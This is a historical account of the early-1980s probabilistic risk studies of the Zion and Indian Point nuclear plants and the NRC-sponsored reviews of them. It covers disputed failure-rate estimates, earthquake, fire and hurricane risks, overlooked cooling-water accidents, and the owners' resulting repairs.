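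The analysts applied Bayes' theorem twice to estimate how often initiating events would occur. They first used the records of many plants to estimate how much plants differ from one another, and then updated the result with Zion's own record. Their data covered 131 reactor-years without a large pipe break, and they estimated that Zion would have one about every 1,100 years. Berry and colleagues found the frequency estimates plausible or somewhat pessimistic.

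Many of the priors came from WASH-1400, whose error bounds the Lewis group had judged too narrow. Rasmussen's team had been 90 percent confident that each failure rate lay between its bounds. The Zion analysts usually treated the same bounds as a 60 percent range, which nearly doubles the spread on a logarithmic scale. For a lognormal distribution with bounds a factor of 10 above and below the median, this change multiplies the mean by about 16.

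Berry and colleagues found that the analysts had not used the wider range in some cases, including burst pipes and ruptured motor-operated valves, and had not explained why. For pipes more than three inches wide, the wider range would have raised the mean failure rate by a factor of about 500. If two of the valves ruptured, reactor water could escape outside the containment. The wider range would have raised the estimated frequency of that accident by a factor of 10,000, or by a factor of about six once the analysts had taken Zion's own record into account. The reviewers wanted the study to explain why it used the wider range in some places and not in others, but they did not claim that the wider range was right.

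Some inputs were opinions. To restore power after a blackout, staff might have to reach the diesel generators or a relay building. The analysts apparently asked the operators how long this would take. Berry and colleagues pointed out that somebody could have timed them instead. Skilled workers usually underestimate how long their tasks take. At the Indian Point hearings, critics later objected to confidence bounds that rested partly on such judgements.

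The analysts corrected an error that is easy to make when combining uncertain numbers. If two identical pumps share one uncertain failure rate, the chance that both fail is the square of the rate's mean plus its variance, which measures the spread. Squaring the mean alone gives too low a figure, because if the rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both pumps. With the posterior from the gamma example, the chance is 3.9 rather than 2.8 in a million. Berry and colleagues called the point excellent, though they thought it could make some estimates too pessimistic.

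To combine uncertain numbers by computer, the analysts replaced each smooth distribution with a short list of values and their probabilities. This could cut off the long tail of high values. Berry and colleagues found that the variance in one calculation, for the systems that recirculate cooling water after a pipe break, was about one-fortieth of the correct value.

### Earthquakes and fires

The utilities' analysts examined earthquakes and fires in detail because the Lewis group had suspected that WASH-1400 understated the risk from both. They also covered floods, high winds, aircraft crashes, other transport accidents and broken turbine blades.

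The analysts calculated earthquake risk from two kinds of curve. A hazard curve shows how often the ground at the site shakes harder than any given level. A fragility curve shows the chance that a building or piece of equipment fails at each level of shaking. With a fault tree, the analysts combined the fragilities of separate parts into a fragility curve for the whole plant. They then multiplied the frequency of each level of shaking by the chance that it would melt the core. Here is an invented example, with shaking measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity:

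| Strength of shaking | Earthquakes per year | Chance of a core melt | Core melts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 g | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 g | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.000003 |
| Above 0.6 g | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 |

The total is 0.0000049 a year, or about one melt in 200,000 years. The middle row contributes most, because weaker earthquakes seldom damage the plant and stronger ones are very rare.

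Because neither the hazard curve nor the fragility curve is known exactly, the analysts at Zion used nine hazard curves and five fragility curves, each with its own probability. Pairing every hazard curve with every fragility curve gives 45 possible melt frequencies, which together form a probability distribution.

Berry and colleagues, along with their consultants, found two weaknesses in this part of the study. The hazard curves levelled off at a maximum strength of shaking, although the seismic analysis behind them included no such limit. The fault tree included only failures caused by the earthquake, so it left out accidents in which, for example, an earthquake disabled one pump while another was out of service for repairs.

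Fires are dangerous because cables for many safety systems run close together. At Indian Point 2, the analysts identified fires that could cut power to the emergency pumps, containment sprays and fan coolers all at once. The same fires would cause coolant to leak through the seals of the main coolant pumps, and the plant would have no means of replacing it or of cooling the containment.

The analysts first estimated how often a fire would start in a particular room. For cable spreading rooms, where cables from all over a plant come together, the industry had recorded two fires in 301 room-years, or about one in 150 years, and the analysts combined this with a prior. They then used the computer program COMPBRN to calculate how a fire would spread, and data on past fires to judge how long it would burn.

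Avery and colleagues congratulated the analysts on attempting such new work but questioned each step. They called the prior "somewhat arbitrary" and the record very sparse. In COMPBRN, a fire always had enough air, however poorly ventilated the room. The reviewers also found that the Indian Point analysts had taken the recorded times for past fires to run from detecting a fire to putting it out, while other analysts had taken the same times to cover only putting it out.

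### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick took seriously the common objection to WASH-1400 that the real danger lay in accidents nobody had thought of. They replied that a risk study of any alternative to nuclear power would have the same gap. They also proposed adding a scenario called "other" to the list to cover everything the analysts had missed. Its frequency can be estimated with Bayes' theorem, because analysts always know that no such accident has happened. If one had, it would already be on the list.

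The owners counted about 1,500 reactor-years of nuclear operation worldwide by 1982, which is too few to show that unlisted accidents are very rare. Updating the gamma prior with shape 0.5 and rate 500 on 1,500 reactor-years with no unlisted accident gives a mean frequency of 0.5 / 2,000, or one in 4,000 reactor-years. That is five times the frequency that WASH-1400 gave for all core melts. An analyst can get a much lower figure only by assuming a lower frequency in the prior.

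The Zion analysts used the idea more narrowly. They argued that they had listed every kind of initiating event, every damage state and every combination of failures that could disable a system. They conceded only that several parts might fail together for a reason they had not identified. For some systems, they allowed for this by assuming that when one part failed, its twin had, on average, a 1.4 percent chance of failing too.

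The allowance for unidentified shared causes of failure usually made little difference. In the low-pressure injection system, one of the emergency cooling systems, it added 0.000012 to a failure probability of about 0.00045. The analysts left it out for the containment sprays, the fan coolers and four other systems because they judged such causes too unlikely to matter. Berry and colleagues calculated that including it could have doubled the estimated failure probability of one of these, the auxiliary feedwater system, which helps to remove decay heat after a shutdown. The allowance's figure of 1.4 percent was a judgement, and the reviewers called its basis vague.

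The Indian Point analysts also had an "other" category, but the NRC's reviewers later found that both studies had left out important accidents. Looking back on the field years afterwards, Garrick said that incompleteness was the criticism of risk studies that stood out most.

### Advances since WASH-1400

The owners' analysts used each plant's own equipment records, drawings, weather and surrounding population, whereas Rasmussen's team had generalized from two plants. They stated their uncertainty at every stage, examined the containment's response in much more detail than Rasmussen's team had, and could trace the final risk back to particular failures. They kept some parts of the older study, WASH-1400. According to GAO, the release categories at Indian Point resembled those in WASH-1400, and the analysts used similar data on the health effects of radiation.

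Some parts of the method had improved more than others. In its 1984 survey, the NRC had fairly high confidence in analysts' ability to identify the main accidents that begin with faults inside a plant, but only moderate confidence for those that begin with earthquakes, fires and floods. It had low confidence in the numerical estimates for this second group, and in estimates of how much radioactive material would escape. The NRC thought that a typical core melt frequency could be wrong by a factor of about 10 in either direction for internal faults, and by a factor of 10 to 30 for external events. Nobody could check these frequencies directly, because core melts were too rare.

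## The Zion study and its reviewers, 1981 to 1984

In December 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave Commonwealth Edison 60 days to evaluate core catchers and filtered vents for Zion, however unlikely a core melt might be. George Klopp, who worked for the company, described these events in an article that accompanies the NRC's *Daily Highlight* (1982). The company had time only for a rough assessment, which put the risk far below what the NRC had feared. It then commissioned a full study to measure the risk, identify the main causes and find out whether new equipment would help. The analysts finished in September 1981 with a report of nearly 6,000 pages.

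### Frequent accidents and harmful ones

Berry and colleagues' review at Sandia listed the analysts' mean frequency for each kind of core melt. Without fires, the figures add up to about 52 melts per million reactor-years, or one in 19,000. That is close to WASH-1400's one in 20,000, but WASH-1400 gave a median, so the Zion estimate was somewhat lower on the same measure.

The most likely path to a core melt began with a small leak, which the analysts expected about once in 28 years. After the emergency pumps empty their storage tank, they must start recirculating the water that has spilled into the containment. The analysts gave this step a 1 in 2,200 chance of failing. Multiplying the two figures gives one melt in 62,000 reactor-years, nearly a third of the total estimated melt frequency.

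The accidents that mattered most for the public were different. Klopp ranked three of them, in this order:

1. An earthquake cuts off all electric power. The analysts expected this to melt the core about once in 180,000 reactor-years.
2. Two closed valves burst, one after the other, and let high-pressure reactor water into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment. They put this at once in 9 million reactor-years.
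3. The plant loses all its power for some other reason, and two pumps that do not need electricity also fail, one that feeds the steam generators and one that sprays the containment.

Derby, in *A Methodology for Reviewing Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, rebuilt the study's calculation in simplified form and likewise found three dominant initiating events.

After a small leak, the containment's cooling would usually still work, and the analysts expected the building to hold. They predicted that it would survive more than 99 percent of core melts. Earthquakes accounted for only about 11 percent of the predicted melts but could also disable the cooling. The analysts presented the harm as curves for five health effects, the main one being early deaths. According to the company's nuclear licensing administrator (Lentine 1982), a single release category, caused mainly by earthquakes, contributed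 most to all five.

The analysts found that a core catcher would not perceptibly reduce the risk and that a filtered vent would reduce it only marginally, because there would be so few containment failures to prevent. Klopp concluded that the NRC should not single out Zion for such equipment.

### The company's own consultants

Commonwealth Edison hired three reviewers: Norman Rasmussen, who had led WASH-1400; Saul Levine of the consulting firm NUS; and Ian Wall of the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. They briefed NRC staff on 10 December 1981. The NRC's *Summary of Meeting of December 10, 1981* (1982) records that they called the study a major step forward from WASH-1400 and found its core melt estimates comparable to those of other risk studies. They thought the treatment of human error was essentially the same as in WASH-1400.

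The consultants also recommended that the NRC check in detail the work on the containment, the path of the radioactive plume, earthquakes and fires, and look closely at how the analysts had estimated releases and assigned uncertainties.

Some of the study's probabilities were around one in a billion. The consultants found these reasonable for the accidents the analysts had considered, but they set a much higher ceiling on anything the analysts might have missed. They believed that:

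- the core melts less than once in 100 reactor-years;
- the containment fails in about one melt out of 100;
- early deaths follow between one in 10 and one in 100 of those failures.

Multiplying the three gives an upper limit of between one in 100,000 and one in a million reactor-years for early deaths from an overlooked accident. So even reviewers who admired the study and were paid by the owner allowed that the overlooked accidents could be 1,000 to 10,000 times as likely as one in a billion.

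The analysts had left out sabotage. Commonwealth Edison held that probabilities could not deal with it adequately, and that an attack would in any case lead to one of the accidents the study already covered.

### Argonne's questions and the company's answers

Early in 1982 David Okrent, a member of the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts, asked for a review by Argonne staff. With limited time and expertise, they concentrated on the general method, the containment and external events. In September Lentine sent the NRC written answers to the comments from Argonne and the committee's other consultants.

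Argonne's reviewers noticed that the analysts had widened the published bounds on human error less than those on equipment failure, treating them as an 80 percent range rather than the usual 60 percent. The reviewers thought the human error bounds should have been widened more than the equipment bounds, because less is known about human error, and suggested treating them as something like a 40 percent range.

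The choice strongly affects the mean. For a lognormal distribution with published bounds a factor of 5 above and below the median, the mean is 2.2 times the median if the bounds enclose 80 percent of the probability, 6.2 times if they enclose 60 percent, and 111 times if they enclose 40 percent.

Lentine replied that the handbook from which the analysts took their human error rates already had wide bounds to allow for the greater uncertainty. This is a fair answer to Argonne's proposed remedy, since stretching a wide range much further soon produces absurd mean values, but it does not show that the handbook's bounds were wide enough. Berry and colleagues were impressed by the effort that had gone into the human error analysis but still judged the results optimistic overall.

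The analysts had not separately modelled mistakes like those the operators made at Three Mile Island, but wrote that "it is felt" that their approach covered them. Another consultant asked what they based this on. Lentine explained that long-term cooling always required at least one correct human action, and that the analysts had put broad bounds on the chance of failure at that point to allow for confusion as well as skipped steps.

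The sharpest exchange concerned the analysts' decision not to use the wider range for the two valves that could burst in series. One consultant concluded from the possible 10,000-fold difference that the method let analysts "get any answers one wishes within the four orders of magnitude". Lentine answered with a saying that consistency is the hallmark of mediocre minds. He wrote that the analysts had widened a range only where the result matched what they believed about the equipment. He attributed the difference to the mean, which he called "an unsuitable measure for expressing risk, period".

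He was right about the arithmetic, and looking at the whole curve avoids the problem. But if analysts accept or reject a rule based on whether they find its answer believable, an outsider who doesn't share their beliefs has no way to check the answer.

Some replies were much shorter. When Argonne's reviewers said the study was optimistic in how it treated linked errors by several operators, and recommended consulting specialists, Lentine disagreed and referred them to his other answers. But the company redrew two event trees in response to the questions, one for a loss of outside power and one for a failure to shut down the nuclear reaction. Lentine wrote that the risk from both was still acceptably low.

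### The cooling water accidents

Berry and colleagues' task was to search the plant analysis for significant omissions and questionable judgements. They ignored most differences smaller than a factor of two and took the company's drawings and descriptions of the plant as accurate. They considered the study "comprehensive and competent" but found that it had missed the most frequent cause of core melts.

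Zion's component cooling water system carried heat away from pumps and other equipment. The analysts expected it to fail completely about once in 1,100 reactor-years, but they thought that the emergency pumps could run without it for a while. The company's own answers to the NRC in 1982 contradicted them: the pumps would fail "in a short period of time". Berry and colleagues worked out what would follow:

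1. The seals around the shafts of the four main coolant pumps lose one source of cooling.
2. The two charging pumps, which also cool the seals, overheat one after the other and fail within about 10 minutes.
3. About 30 minutes later the seals give way, and 1,200 gallons of reactor water a minute escape.
4. The safety injection pumps start up to replace the water, but they depend on the same cooling system and fail in about 5 minutes.
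5. The core melts unless staff restore cooling to those pumps within about 45 minutes.

The reviewers estimated that this would happen once in 5,000 reactor-years, almost four times the original study's frequency for all core melts. They also added accidents in which a loss of outside power led to the same failure. The table gives both sets of estimates, again without fires.

| Kind of core melt | Zion study, per million reactor-years | Berry and colleagues, per million reactor-years |
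|---|---|---|
| Early melt, containment cooling works | 15 | 330 |
| Early melt, no containment cooling | 5.8 | 10 |
| Late melt, containment cooling works | 31 | 27 |
| Reactor water escapes outside the containment | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Total | 52 | 370 |

The total melt frequency rose sevenfold, to one melt in 2,700 reactor-years, and failures of component cooling water accounted for about 85 percent of the total. Nine of the reviewers' 14 leading accidents were missing from the analysts' list. Almost all the increase came from accidents in which the containment's cooling still worked. If the containment was as strong as the analysts believed, the danger to the public rose much less than the melt frequency.

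The new numbers were uncertain. For early melts that began with a fault inside the plant and had containment cooling, the reviewers' 95 percent limits ran from 20 to 2,000 per million reactor-years. The reviewers did not attempt limits for the combined totals, because the data on external events were too sparse.

The review also found that nobody at Zion was testing the equipment that cooled the emergency pump rooms. On pessimistic assumptions, an undetected fault in this equipment could have raised the core melt frequency by a factor of 50. The company agreed to start monthly tests, and Berry and colleagues calculated their totals as if the tests were already in place.

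The company's consultants did not include cooling water among the subjects they told the NRC to check. Payment alone cannot explain the difference between the two reviews. The consultants gave their briefing three months after the study came out, while Berry and colleagues published in May 1984 and could use the company's answers about the pumps.

### The company disputes the new numbers

Commonwealth Edison objected to a draft of the review in September 1983, and Berry and colleagues published its main objections with their replies. The company had found errors, including one about how often the diesel generators would be available, which the reviewers corrected. The two sides still disagreed widely about cooling water.

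The company now calculated that an unrecovered loss of component cooling water would happen about once in 300,000 reactor-years. The reviewers' estimate for the resulting core melt was some 60 times higher. The company argued that 94 percent of pipe breaks begin as slow leaks, which staff would notice. Berry and colleagues replied that the pipe-break rate already excluded those leaks, so the company was subtracting them twice. The company had also taken the operators' chance of fixing the problem from the analysis of a different system. The reviewers complained that the company's new frequency was the third they had seen for the same event.

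The company and the reviewers disagreed just as much about the pump seals. Citing a letter from Westinghouse, the company said that each pump would probably leak 10 to 13 gallons a minute, not 300. The reviewers replied that the figure of 300 came from the Zion study and that the NRC still accepted it until better tests were available. If the seals held, the reviewers' estimate of the total melt frequency would fall by about a factor of ten.

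The two sides also disagreed about how long a loss of outside power would last. The Zion analysts made their own estimates, while Berry and colleagues used a record of actual power losses at American plants.

| Time after losing outside power | Chance it is still off, Zion study | Chance it is still off, industry record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 1 hour | 0.046 | 0.38 |
| 4 hours | 0.00011 | 0.25 |

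The company argued that the industry record was misleading because at least one diesel generator was running in nearly all the recorded cases, so reconnecting the plant was not urgent. This is a reasonable point, but it hardly justifies a chance of one in 9,000 at four hours. Zion had never lost outside power, and the reviewers could find no stated basis for the analysts' curve. They speculated that recovery at Zion might even be slower than average, since a plant with so many connections to the grid would probably lose power only in a very large failure.

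The risk from fires remained unresolved. The analysts had calculated it for only two rooms and found it insignificant. Berry and colleagues objected that cables for all three auxiliary feedwater pumps ran through one of those rooms. The company answered that staff could operate one of the pumps by hand, and the reviewers replied that someone should then estimate how likely staff were to succeed during a fire. A rough calculation suggested that fires could raise the frequency of early melts without containment cooling from 10 to 80 per million reactor-years. The reviewers recommended a new fire analysis.

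### Brookhaven and the evacuation

Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed the rest of the study for the NRC, covering the containment and the harm to the public. In response to its comments, the company raised the expected frequency of losing outside power from once in 18 years to once in 15.

Brookhaven's draft also estimated more early deaths than the study, an increase Brookhaven attributed to more frequent core melts after earthquakes. Speis (1983), in *Review of Brookhaven Zion Probabilistic Safety Study Evaluation (Vol. II)*, questioned this explanation on behalf of the NRC staff. Sandia's team had not changed the earthquake frequency, so the extra deaths apparently came only from a different assumption about evacuation. Speis asked Brookhaven to state its evacuation assumptions and justify its changes to the radioactive releases. The draft relied mainly on mean values, and Speis wanted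 the summary to include risk curves and a discussion of uncertainty. He attributed some of the confusion to having two laboratories review one study.

### A second estimate of earthquake risk

The NRC had separate evidence on the accident that contributed most to the harm. In 1978 it began paying Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to develop a method for calculating earthquake risk, and Livermore used Zion as its test case. *Impact of Assumptions Concerning Containment Failure on the Risk from Nuclear Power Plants* (Lappa, 1984) says the Zion assessment was completed in October 1982.

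The Zion study's mean estimate was 5.6 core melts from earthquakes per million reactor-years. Livermore's analysts had a best point estimate of 3.6 per million. They also ran an uncertainty calculation, and Livermore's *Summary report on the Seismic Safety Margins Research Program* gives its median as 30 per million, with a 10 percent chance that the true frequency was below 0.6 and a 10 percent chance that it was above 800.

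The owner's estimate looks cautious or optimistic depending on which Livermore figure it is compared with. It is higher than Livermore's point estimate but only about a fifth of Livermore's median. If Livermore's range is roughly lognormal, its mean is about one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, more than 100 times the Zion study's mean. Berry and colleagues had accepted the Zion study's figure and would have been surprised if it were wrong by more than a factor of 10. Livermore's median is within that margin, but its upper bound is far outside it.

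Several differences in method could have pushed Livermore's median up. The Zion analysts related damage to ground shaking, while Livermore's team calculated how each building, pipe and pump would move. Cummings (1984) explained in *The Seismic Safety Margins Research Program* that Zion stood on shallow soil over hard rock, which can amplify some vibrations by a factor of 2 to 10. Pipes between buildings on separate foundations were also vulnerable, because the buildings could move in different directions. One of Sandia's consultants thought that removing the Zion analysts' cap on the strength of shaking would probably raise the mean moderately. Livermore's fault trees also included 533 human and maintenance errors, while the Zion fault tree covered only earthquake damage. These differences don't explain why Livermore's point estimate was lower than the Zion study's.

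The two teams agreed on one weak spot, the service water pumps that cooled the diesel generators. In the Zion study's main earthquake accident, the shaking disabled these pumps and cut off outside power. Livermore's team found that the pump house roof was relatively weak and assumed that its collapse would disable all six pumps.

Livermore's estimate left out the effect of shaking on electrical relays, which can flicker open and shut during an earthquake. The analysts had assumed that this would do no lasting harm. Cummings later thought that including the effect would raise Livermore's median estimate by a factor of ten or more, to at least one core melt from earthquakes in about 3,300 reactor-years. That is close to Sandia's estimate for all causes except fire.

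## The Indian Point study and Sandia's review of its accident frequencies, 1982

The owners of Indian Point sent their 12-volume study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 1982, after two years of work by more than 50 specialists. According to GAO, the study's mean estimates were one core melt in 2,100 reactor-years at unit 2 and one in 5,300 at unit 3. The medians were one in 2,500 and one in 11,000.

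These were high figures for an owner to publish. The same firm had estimated about one in 19,000 for Zion the year before. In 1980 the NRC's task force had estimated one in 100,000 for Indian Point once that year's precautions were in place. Fires, earthquakes and storms accounted for much of the difference, making up 82 percent of the owners' total at unit 2. Even without them, the owners' figure for unit 2 was about one in 11,000, nine times the task force's.

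| Cause of core melt | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 43% | 33% |
| Earthquakes | 30% | Under "all other" |
| High winds | 9% | Under "all other" |
| Pipe breaks and other losses of coolant | 10% | 61% |
| All other causes | 8% | 6% |

The two reactors share a site, so they face the same storms and earthquakes, but their buildings differ. Unit 2's control building was a light frame covered with siding, in a corner formed by other buildings. A strong earthquake could make the buildings sway and collide, which might bring down the control room ceiling. Soil also lay against one side of unit 2's containment, and an earthquake could push it into the wall. Unit 3 was less vulnerable in both respects, and small leaks accounted for 45 percent of its estimated core melts.

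At a 1984 briefing for the commissioners, Frank Rowsome, the NRC staff's main witness on risk, gave another reason for the prominence of earthquakes and storms. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, he said the plant was unusually well protected against internal faults. Each unit had three diesel generators, while two were common elsewhere, and the site had three gas turbines as further backup. There was only one route by which reactor water could escape through burst valves into pipes outside the containment, compared with three to six at most similar plants.

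Rowsome was talking mainly about accidents that release a lot of radioactive material. For core melts of all kinds, the owners' estimate of the frequency from internal faults at unit 2 was about twice the estimate for Zion.

### How Sandia worked

The NRC hired Sandia National Laboratories to check the accident frequencies, as it did for Zion. NRC staff and Brookhaven reviewed the analysis of the containment and of the harm to the public. Sandia's draft, *Review and Evaluation of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982), took three and a half months and about 20 person-months of work. Jack Hickman, who supervised the group, sent it to the NRC on 25 August. In the covering letter, Hickman (1982) called the findings preliminary until the NRC had commented on them.

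After Sandia drafted its review, its reviewers met the owners' analysts, who reworked parts of their study in response to the draft. Sandia published the final version in December. GAO found only slight differences between the draft and final versions.

The study gave frequencies for several hundred core melt accidents that began with internal faults. In January 1983, Israel, Hickman and colleagues explained to the licensing board in *Direct Testimony* (1983) how the reviewers had handled so many. The reviewers examined in depth the 18 accidents that the owners' analysts had ranked as most important, 10 at unit 2 and 8 at unit 3. They also checked the event trees, fault trees, failure data and human error estimates for mistakes that might have kept some other accident off the list. They considered the work state of the art and the analysts competent.

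Some of the owners' inputs looked pessimistic. The analysts expected a large pipe break about once in 500 reactor-years, about 20 times the frequency in WASH-1400 or in a recent NRC-sponsored study of the Arkansas Nuclear One plant. Sandia National Laboratories attributed the difference to the use of Bayes' theorem, which can produce a fairly high rate from a short record with no failures.

For small leaks, the reviewers found two errors that roughly cancelled out. The analysts had left out leaks through the seals of the main coolant pumps, but they had counted every relief valve that stuck open, even when operators had stopped the leak within minutes.

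The reviewers kept the owners' pipe-break rates in their own calculations. Sanford Israel, the NRC risk analyst who testified with the Sandia team, said the resulting melt frequencies might be somewhat high. The staff did not try to settle the question, because these accidents usually left the containment's cooling intact and contributed little to the harm outside the plant.

### A modification that the owners postponed

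A reactor sometimes has to shut down at once, for example when it loses outside power or the water supply to its steam generators. If the control rods fail to go in, the nuclear reaction continues and the pressure can rise dangerously. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram, where "scram" means a rapid shutdown.

Regulators and manufacturers had argued since 1969 about how likely a reactor's shutdown system was to fail. According to Giachetti's *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt*, the manufacturers thought it would fail at most once in a million attempts. The regulator's staff put the chance about 1,000 times higher, because one shared fault could disable many parts together. In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at one of the Browns Ferry reactors did not insert fully.

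The Indian Point analysts had assumed nine improvements, including new equipment for coping with such a failure. In their letter to the NRC, the Power Authority of the State of New York and Consolidated Edison described the equipment as a commitment under an NRC order. During the review, Sandia's team learned that the owners planned to postpone it.

The owners' analysts accepted the point and redrew the event tree without the equipment, and Sandia used the new figures. GAO reported that the change raised the estimated frequency of core melts from a failure to shut down to about 17 times the earlier figure at unit 2 and 23 times at unit 3.

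The multiples are large because the original estimates were very small. The staff later listed 22 such melts per million reactor-years at unit 2, which implies that the owners' first figure was a little over one. The correction therefore added only about 20 to a total that the staff put at 1,000 per million. The kind of error is more worrying than its size, because the analysts had described equipment that the plants did not have, and nobody could have discovered this by checking their arithmetic.

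### Hurricanes

The owners attributed 9 percent of unit 2's estimated core melt frequency to high winds, or about 43 melts per million reactor-years. The control building's siding made it vulnerable to wind as well as earthquakes, and the diesel generator building had the same weakness. A hurricane could bring down the power lines to the site and wreck the backup power equipment. Without power, the plant would lose the pumps that cool the core and the fans and sprays that cool the containment.

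Sandia's reviewers objected to "questionable assumptions made about the hurricane hazard", the estimate of how often extreme winds would reach the site. They calculated that hurricanes would melt the core 20 times as often as the owners' analysts had estimated. Other reviewers for the NRC called the difference "modest in an absolute sense", because the uncertainties were so large.

It had a large effect on the total. The 43 melts per million included those caused by tornadoes as well as hurricanes. If hurricanes caused half of them, multiplying that half by 20 gives about 430 per million, almost as much as the owners' estimate for all causes together.

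GAO's account does not include the owners' technical reply to this criticism. Its auditors did not assess rebuttals, partly because they lacked time and partly because the owners were reluctant to supply any during the hearings. The owners did agree to shut unit 2 down when a hurricane threatened.

### The broken cooling-water pipe

Indian Point, like Zion, had a component cooling water system. The owners' analysts had considered what would happen if its pumps stopped, which they expected about once in 500 reactor-years, but not if a pipe broke. When the pumps stop, the water stays in the system and staff may be able to restart one, but a large break drains the water. Sandia National Laboratories described the plant's responses to the two faults as "quite different".

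A large pipe break could melt the core in much the same way as at Zion, through leaking pump seals and emergency pumps that fail without cooling. The operators would have about an hour to prevent it. They had little or no written guidance, so the reviewers used a deliberately pessimistic figure for the chance that the operators would fail. On these assumptions, the pipe break became the leading estimated cause of core melts at unit 3. The staff later estimated 38 melts per million reactor-years for unit 2.

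Those numbers depend on two weak estimates. Sandia's reviewers acknowledged that nobody knew the rate of large pipe breaks with any precision. The reviewers and the owners' analysts also both assumed that the pump seals would always fail without cooling. Rowsome told the commissioners in 1984 that the true chance of failure was probably one in ten or one in 100, though the staff had too little experimental evidence to say. At one in ten, the figure for unit 2 would fall from 38 per million to about four.

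The NRC had given Sandia a list of initiating events that the owners' analysts might have missed. The accident came from this list, which included a broken cooling pipe, and not from the list of 18 that the reviewers studied in depth. Rowsome said the study was weak on "auxiliary systems", such as cooling water, compressed air for instruments and direct-current power, so the staff had asked Sandia to look there for unpleasant surprises. Two years later Sandia reported a similar gap in the Zion study, which the same firm had done.

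The owners' analysts had included an "other" category for accidents they had overlooked, and gave it a low probability because no such accident had ever happened. A Sandia analyst told GAO that the category therefore did not provide for omissions as likely as the broken pipe. Sandia's reviewers could make a better estimate only because somebody had thought of that specific accident, which let them calculate its frequency from the rate of pipe breaks.

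### Corrections in both directions

The table gives the mean frequencies from Israel and colleagues, in core melts per million reactor-years, for accidents that begin with internal faults. It leaves out fires, earthquakes and storms.

| Kind of core melt | Unit 2, owners | Unit 2, Sandia | Unit 3, owners | Unit 3, Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early melt, containment cooling works | 54 | 120 | 18 | 180 |
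| Late melt, containment cooling works | 34 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Melt without containment cooling | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Burst valves let reactor water out of the containment | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Broken steam generator tube and stuck valve | Not included | 0.52 | Not included | 0.20 |
| Total | 90 | 220 | 130 | 280 |

Sandia's totals were more than twice the owners', but nearly all of the increase came from accidents in which the containment's cooling still worked. The tenfold rise in the estimated frequency of early melts at unit 3 was mainly due to the broken cooling pipe. Sandia estimated a slightly lower frequency than the owners had for melts without containment cooling, which are much more dangerous to the public.

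The study also omitted the last kind of accident in the table. When a tube in a steam generator breaks, reactor water flows into the steam side. If a safety valve there sticks open, radioactive material can bypass the containment and escape into the air. The NRC staff also considered several tubes breaking together, so they raised Sandia's estimates to 2 per million for each unit. The owners' analysts agreed to redo this part of their study.

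They also agreed that the fault trees for the service water, the auxiliary feedwater and the containment's fan coolers needed changes. For some systems, the reviewers had newer records of several parts failing from one cause, and these pointed to higher failure rates than the owners' analysts had used. But the reviewers thought the analysts had been too pessimistic in assuming that the main feedwater system could never help remove decay heat after a shutdown.

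Human error was the hardest part to check. The reviewers looked closely at four tasks that operators would have to carry out after a loss of coolant, when the emergency pumps start to recirculate water. They raised the estimated chance of error for two and lowered it for the other two. The plant had no written procedure, or only a limited one, for other actions such as "feed and bleed", in which operators pump water into the reactor and let steam out through relief valves. For these, the reviewers again assumed a pessimistic chance of failure.

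The owners' analysts also assumed that operators would refill the tank that supplied the containment sprays, to keep the sprays running throughout an accident. The emergency procedures did not mention refilling the tank. When Sandia's reviewers assumed that nobody would refill it, the estimated frequency of late melts without containment cooling rose.

Sometimes the reviewers had competing models and no way to choose between them. For the burst valves, Sandia's draft gave 0.3 to 0.5 melts per million and its final report gave 0.2. Israel used 0.4, towards the high end, in the staff's calculations because no such accident had ever happened and the differences were small.

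### The revised totals

After adding fires, earthquakes and storms, the NRC staff estimated one core melt in 1,000 reactor-years at unit 2 and one in 1,500 at unit 3, before any repairs. These frequencies were about twice the owners' mean for unit 2 and about three and a half times their mean for unit 3. The unit 3 estimate was also above the owners' 90 percent upper bound of one in 1,800.

The accidents in Sandia's table explain less than half of the increase. At unit 2, subtracting them from the staff's total leaves roughly 780 melts per million from fires, earthquakes and storms, compared with about 390 in the owners' study. The new hurricane estimate could account for the whole difference. At unit 3, the same subtraction leaves roughly 390 per million, compared with about 60. Most of the rise there probably came from fires, because fires had dominated the owners' figure for these causes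 and the staff identified a fire as the unit's main weakness.

Israel and colleagues thought the estimates for internal faults agreed reasonably well with those for other plants. Israel also told the board "I cannot confirm" that the estimates of core-melt frequencies were correct in an absolute sense. Gaps in the data, the models and the list of accidents could have made them wrong.

### Four weaknesses and their repair

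By September 1982 the staff had identified the accidents that contributed most to the risk. Four weaknesses, three at unit 2 and one at unit 3, accounted for about 90 percent of the staff's risk estimate. The owners volunteered a repair for each:

- **Earthquake at unit 2.** The control building could collide with its neighbours. The owners installed a bumper between it and the superheater building.
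- **Hurricane at unit 2.** High winds could cut off all power. The owners accepted a new operating rule that required them to shut the reactor down if a hurricane threatened the site.
- **Fire at unit 2 and fire at unit 3.** At each unit, most of the power and control cables ran through a single tunnel. The owners added separate power cables for a component cooling water pump and a charging pump, so that the seals of the main coolant pumps would stay cool during certain fires.

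The tunnels were already well known, and the owners had laid alternative cables for the equipment they thought they would need after a fire there. Their analysts found that this equipment was not enough, because one fire could both make the pump seals leak and disable the emergency pumps. An engineer checking each system separately could easily miss this combination, which an event tree is well suited to finding.

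Unlike the other repairs, which strengthen the buildings, the hurricane rule gives staff longer to restore power before the core is in danger. A reactor that has already shut down when the storm arrives produces much less decay heat.

The NRC staff used ordinary engineering analysis as well as the risk calculations to confirm that the weaknesses were real and that the repairs would remove or greatly reduce them. They preferred these repairs to filtered vents and similar equipment partly because the owners could finish them before the reactors restarted in 1982 and 1983. The repairs were also cheap, and the staff later valued them at about 100 times their cost.

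According to the staff's slides for the 1984 briefing, some of the voluntary repairs brought the plants into partial compliance with existing rules, so the regulator could already have demanded that work. Still, the owners acted within months on the serious faults found by the analysts they had paid.

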